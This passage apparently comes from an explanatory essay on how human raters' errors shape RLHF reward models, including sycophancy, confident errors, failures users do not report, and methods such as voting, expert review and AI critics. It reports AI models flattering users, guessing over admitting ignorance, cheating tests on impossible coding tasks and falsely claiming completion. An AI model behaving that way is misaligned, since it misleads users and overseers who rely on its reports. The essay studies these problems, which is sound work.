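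OpenAI says the new reward probably contributed by weakening the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also lists changes to memory and fresher data as possible causes, but gives no results that separate their effects. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training and its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) to steer the model away from sycophancy.

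### How people rate flattery now

More recent experiments suggest that people like supportive answers, but only up to a point. In two studies, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the answers became openly sycophantic. Raters can therefore see heavy flattery as a fault and could correct it, but they may keep rewarding mild flattery.

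Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy first, one instructed to be mildly agreeable, and one instructed to be strongly agreeable. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one version and rated it out of 5. Separately, the researchers tested how often each version ended up with the right answer when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one.

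| | Accuracy first | Default | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers under pressure | 82% | 60% | 9% |
| Agreement with users' views on one benchmark (50% is neutral) | 55% | 72% | 90% |

People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default on respect, satisfaction and trust. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76, against 4.41 for the default. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the default, which was already quite agreeable.

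The discussion topics had no right answers, so the ratings aren't evidence that people prefer false statements. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone. But a developer who chose the version with the highest user satisfaction would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure.

### Confident mistakes

A confident tone can hide factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked some of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks weren't fully independent.

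More assertive answers tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because people reward assertiveness, or because they find good answers more assertive. Llama 2's chat model, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

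Leading models in late 2026 differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. That result predates the October revision of the questions, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's.

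The rate leaves out how much a model knows. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets us work out the rest:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. A rater who can't check facts can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and may well prefer either to "I don't know".

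Automatic rewards can encourage guessing even when no human rates the answers. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. If wrong answers lose a point, guessing scores better on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The choice of prompts could matter too, because if the model can answer nearly all of them, "I don't know" is rarely the better reply.

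Artificial Analysis measures the finished models, so its figures can't distinguish these causes. But the large differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

### Failures that users don't report

Developers who learn from users' reactions also have to account for users who don't signal a problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. AI models first tagged each turn with signals, such as a frustrated user or an AI accepting a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of a problem.

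It classed 63% of the conversations as failures. Of these, 12% were visible, 9% were mixed and 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In some invisible failures, the AI confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. In others, it answered a different question from the one the user meant, and the mismatch went unnoticed. In the most common kind, the conversation ended abruptly, which is harder to interpret because people also leave when they have what they need.

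Two AI annotators agreed on 94% of the failure labels when they worked from the same tags, and on 86% when they read the conversations. The higher agreement doesn't show that the tags were right. The 79% also includes many conversations in which the user wrote only one message and so never responded to the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how often users stay silent when they have a chance to object.

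To see whether newer models have the same problem, the researchers gave four of them 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this means little because no user saw the new answers. The annotator was also from the same generation as the models it judged, and may have missed mistakes it would have made itself.

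The change in particular faults is more informative:

| Fault | ChatGPT, 2023–24 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation stalls | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| The answer drifts off topic | 3.7% | 0% |
| The model answers without asking for needed details | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| The model silently assumes what the user meant | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| The model gives more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

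The first two faults, which are easy to see, almost disappeared. Silent assumptions fell by only about a third, and excess material, which can make an answer look thorough, became more common. The prediction implies this pattern. But Potts and Sudhof listed only the faults that had changed most, and a more capable model may stay on topic regardless of how its developer trains it.

Because raters see two answers, they might also catch some failures that users miss. If one answer takes "bank" to mean a riverbank and the other a place to keep money, the rater can at least see that the request was ambiguous. If both answers make the same assumption, comparing them doesn't reveal the ambiguity.

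### Errors in AI-written research

Reviewers of AI-written research face a harder version of the same problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. It focuses on tasks that have no clear test of success and that people misjudge in consistent ways, such as deciding whether an experiment on one model reveals anything about the next. If people train agents to produce convincing work on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people don't catch.

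Review alone explains part of this. Suppose reviewers receive 100 flawed papers, 80 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones. If they catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, they miss 4 papers with obvious errors and 18 with subtle ones. Papers with subtle errors then make up 82% of the flawed papers that remain, up from 20%. Review has still removed 78 flawed papers, and the same shift happens when people do the research.

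Bowkis and colleagues therefore need further reasons to think that AI-written research would be worse. One is that training optimises an agent's work for approval more strongly than a career optimises a person's. Another is that agents may make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

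Agents that share training data may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Reviewers who checked each paper separately could easily miss that the papers share an assumption.

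The paper's evidence from current models is less direct. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed the task. Even without any rater error, this behaviour could come from automatic rewards for passing tests, or from a lack of training tasks in which the right response is to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They argue from how training works that errors will become harder to spot, and they don't compare the errors reviewers miss in AI-written research with those they miss in human research.

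## What would reduce the errors that cost most?

Extra raters, a "tie" option and strength labels reduce random errors, which fall mostly on near-ties. They do little about hidden flaws because they rely on what raters already see. To catch one, a rater needs new information, such as a missing fact, a test or a critique that points to the flawed line. This help costs more per comparison and introduces its own errors, so it also matters which pairs get it.

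### Asking more raters

Suppose three raters judge a pair independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where the first term covers three right answers and the second exactly two. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Adding two more raters moves these figures to 84% and 32%.

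In the invented set of 1,000 comparisons, a vote of three would change the expected loss as follows:

| Kind of pair | Loss with one rater | Loss with three |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 82 | 78 |
| Large gap, visible | 20 | 3 |
| Large gap, hidden flaw | 90 | 97 |
| Total | 192 | 178 |

Voting removes most of the loss from lapses on visible gaps, but it triples the number of ratings and reduces the total loss by only 7%. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per comparison, the 2,000 extra ratings cost $2,000 to $20,000. If the developer knew which 30 pairs had hidden flaws, it could instead spend that money on checking them, at $67 to $667 per pair. Raising accuracy on those pairs from 40% to 90% would reduce the loss by 75 units, more than five times the reduction from voting.

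Agreement figures don't show whether a vote makes judgments more accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that a vote of three raised agreement on OpenAI's Reddit summaries from 72% to 77%. Independent raters who were each right 83% of the time would produce nearly the same rise, from 72% to 78%. Independent raters who were each right only 17% of the time would also produce a rise from 72% to 78%, but voting would lower their accuracy from 17% to 8%.

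### Ties and strength labels

A tie option spares raters from guessing. About 22% of the comparisons in HelpSteer2's training data and 6% of those in HelpSteer3's are ties, and Khorasani and colleagues dropped them before training. If raters chose a tie because they missed a flaw in one response, dropping the comparison avoids teaching the model the wrong preference but doesn't teach it the right one.

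Strength labels let training treat "much better" differently from "slightly better". In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues published a method that builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method trains the model to favour the chosen answer by a wider margin when the rater's preference was stronger. It also uses noise estimates and corrects for answer length. The table shows how often versions of an 8-billion-parameter model beat the same model trained with standard DPO; 50% means no difference.

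| Training method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength labels only | 58% | 55% |
| Strength labels and length correction | 62% | 57% |
| Strength labels, length correction and noise estimates | 68% | 65% |
| SimPO, an earlier method with length correction but no strength labels | 61% | 59% |

The 800-prompt results are more reliable because the researchers had used the 400 prompts to choose their best version. Strength labels alone helped the 8-billion-parameter model slightly and made no clear difference to the 1-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from combining the labels with the other two changes.

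A reward model rather than people judged these contests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a different set of prompts, the full method won 21.6% of contests against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 16.4% for standard DPO. Neither evaluation used gold labels, so we can't tell whether the trained models produced fewer hidden flaws. Strength labels could make such flaws more common. A rater who is sure that New York is further north than Rome may label the wrong answer "much better", and the method then trains the model to prefer that answer by a wider margin.

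Other methods try to discount doubtful labels. Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat unanimous pairs differently from pairs that divide raters. This should help with near-ties, but raters who all miss the same flaw will still agree. In simulated robot experiments by Li and colleagues, a method designed to remove random errors did worse than no filter in most settings where the errors followed a pattern. A filter that looks for surprising labels probably misses errors that match what the reward model has already learned.

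### Keeping only the pairs raters agree on

Gooding and Mansoor tested a simpler filter. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the balanced set best predicted people's choices on new pairs, and the one trained on the low-agreement set did worst.

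They warn that high-agreement pairs can teach superficial lessons, because raters agree most when one summary is plainly worse. Their other measurements support this only in part. The table shows how closely each reward model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries, with 1 as a perfect match in ranking:

| What experts rated | High-agreement pairs | Balanced range |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.35 | 0.54 |
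| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Consistency with the facts in the article | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Models learned less about structure and the choice of content from the high-agreement pairs than from the low-agreement pairs, but much more about factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. A developer who used only one kind of pair would therefore lose something. Neither kind protects against flaws that every rater misses.

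### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also save money by asking people only about the most informative pairs. A common rule, which *CoAct* (2026) uses as a baseline, picks the pairs where the model is least certain which answer people will prefer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects near-ties because they are the most ambiguous, and reports more accurate reward models than earlier selection methods produced. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a similar rule on modern language models and found random selection hard to improve on.

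Suppose a reward model scores two party notes equally but scores the dangerous bean recipe 3 units above the safe one. It then predicts that 95% of raters will prefer the dangerous recipe. Under the logistic formula, the information in a label is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the predicted share. This equals 0.25 for the notes and 0.045 for the recipes, so the rule gives a label on the notes more than five times as much weight. Labels therefore go to near-ties instead of the pair on which the reward model's prediction is confident and wrong.

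*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses questions by their likely effect on behaviour. It takes many reward functions that fit the answers so far and selects the question most likely to make them agree on, say, how they rank possible actions. This avoids questions about details that don't affect the result. In the paper's experiments, it did up to 85% better than the leading method at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. But if all the plausible reward functions overrate the same flaw, they already agree, so the method has no basis for selecting a question about it.

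*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge. This approach has the same gap, and the second judge may also repeat the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a cheap AI judge called Jev and three language models on 5,003 judgements based on written criteria. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the ideal cut-off for uncertainty. The study counted any mismatch with human labels as an error, though, so some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels.

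### Sending pairs to experts

Experts can supply the missing facts, but their time is scarce. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgements can improve them. It also describes people with the expertise to judge long texts as notoriously hard to hire.

Recent work therefore tries to ration expert time. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) chooses which questions to send to which specialist within a fixed budget. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) directs experts to texts that AI models label differently, and uses their decisions to improve the labelling instructions, so that one decision can guide many later labels.

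Disagreement is a poor guide to hidden flaws, however. Suppose three raters judge each pair in the invented set, and the developer sends every split vote to an expert. The experts would get about 700 pairs, of which about 22 have hidden flaws. That is 3%, the same share as in the whole set, so picking 700 pairs at random would find about as many. Near-ties split raters about as often as these flaws do, and there are far more of them. If only one rater in ten could see a flaw, the vote would split only 27% of the time.

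Choosing answers for expert review by subject would probably work better. A developer could send every answer about home canning, drug doses or login code to someone who knows that field, whether or not the raters disagreed. The reviewer's knowledge has to match the subject closely. In *EduPanel*, a study of teaching videos (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. An AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

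### More time and better tests

Extra time helps most when raters haven't finished reading or checking, and less when they don't know what to look for. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so they apparently didn't look longer when a figure was wrong.

A test that someone can run, such as entering a refund in the gym software, makes a flaw visible to every rater. The developer pays for the test once and can reuse it on later outputs. But somebody has to think of the test, and raters may trust a program more because it passed tests that didn't check for the flaw.

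### Measuring what raters miss

Developers can estimate a rater's miss rate by mixing in pairs with known answers, often called golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They chose pairs on which a reward model was very confident, and tested them with 90 online raters. Raters who got all of these questions right were also more accurate on the other pairs. This accuracy gap was larger than the gap between raters who passed and failed checks such as "Please select the first option", which are easy to spot as tests.

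Because these questions have clear answers, they are useful for finding raters who aren't paying attention. They can't measure how often an attentive rater misses a hidden flaw, because a pair with a well-hidden flaw doesn't look clear to most people, and the reward model may score the wrong response much higher. To measure that, the developer has to plant flaws in some responses.

Dong and colleagues ran a similar test by altering 26 of the scores that their AI judge had given to the teaching videos. The 12 raters, who had been told only that the AI could be wrong, caught 44% of the altered scores and objected to 10% of the sound ones, which implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught larger errors more often (29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four). But the researchers had excluded errors that required outside knowledge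 to detect, so this pattern may not apply to flaws such as the one in the bean recipe.

A developer needs many planted flaws to measure how often an individual rater misses them. If a rater misses 40%, the developer needs about 90 flaws to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 21 points. Pooling results across raters reduces the number of flaws each rater needs to see, but it hides differences between raters.

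Planting flaws also makes them more common, and people catch a larger share of flaws when flaws are common. The measured miss rate will therefore probably be lower than the rate in ordinary work. The developer also has to measure how often raters object to sound answers, or it can't tell whether they have become better at detecting flaws or just more ready to object.

### AI critics and their blind spots

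AI critics are far cheaper than experts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors at about 4 cents each, and the worst caught 30. A specialised commercial service caught 57 at nearly $9 each. Together, the systems caught 93.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. If the systems had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times. Some errors were evidently hard for every system, and adding another similar critic does little to catch them. Raters may well miss omissions too, since nothing on the page draws attention to them.

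Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when a developer pools critics. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both false alarms and missed mistakes for an AI system that checks AI research papers. People confirmed 83% of the 316 mistakes the system reported, and the system found 60% of the 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted. CriticGPT also traded off catching real bugs against reporting invented ones.

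A critic that always objects gives a rater little useful information. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), AI models reviewed claims that each contained a particular flaw. A researcher checked 100 of the reviews and found that all of them raised some concern, but 56 did not identify the real flaw. A rater would learn nothing from the fact that a review objected, and would often look in the wrong place by following its details.

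Critics do better when they have something to check against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges without the source document had a balanced accuracy of at most 59%, where 50% is chance. With the document, every judge reached at least 77%. Supplying the source is probably cheaper than hiring an expert, if a reliable source exists.

Critics can also share the raters' preference for polished writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, on a scale like the one used for chess. The researchers suspect the judge mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality. If raters and critic prefer the same polished but wrong answer, the critique will make the raters more confident in their mistake.

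### How to test the two views

An experiment could separate the near-tie view from the hidden-flaw view by varying the true gap, visibility and length independently. The researchers would start with sound answers and add one flaw to a copy of each, so that every pair had a gold label. They would then vary three things:

- **True gap.** Specialists who know about the flaw rate it as trivial or serious.
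- **Visibility.** Some raters see a note that makes the flaw easy to recognise, such as a warning about botulism beside both recipes, and others see the same pair without it.
- **Length.** The flaw appears either in a short answer or among many pages of sound material.

The researchers should not define a hidden flaw as one that raters miss, since that would guarantee the result. Adding or removing the note changes how visible the flaw is without changing the true gap between the answers. The flawed answer should also have the more confident tone in only half the pairs, so that the researchers can measure the bias toward confidence separately.

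With two levels of each factor, there are eight kinds of pair. Fifty pairs of each kind, with four raters per pair, would require 1,600 judgements. At Lambert's estimate, these would cost $1,600 to $16,000, plus the specialists' time. If raters see most serious flaws without help, their error rate should fall as flaws get more serious, with or without the note. If serious flaws are hidden, the error rate without the note should stay near 50% or rise above it, however serious the flaw. Length could matter in either case. If it adds noise, most of the extra errors should be on pairs with smaller gaps, but if it makes raters stop reading, they should also miss more serious flaws.

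These results would show whether hidden flaws mislead raters but not how common such flaws are. Litvak likewise notes that errors planted in papers may differ from those researchers make. The developer would also need specialists to check a random sample of ordinary comparisons. In the invented example, the break-even rate is 2% of pairs with hidden flaws. At that rate, a sample of 100 pairs would include no flawed pairs 13% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. Multiplying the frequency of each kind of pair by its error rate and its true gap would then show which kind does the most harm.
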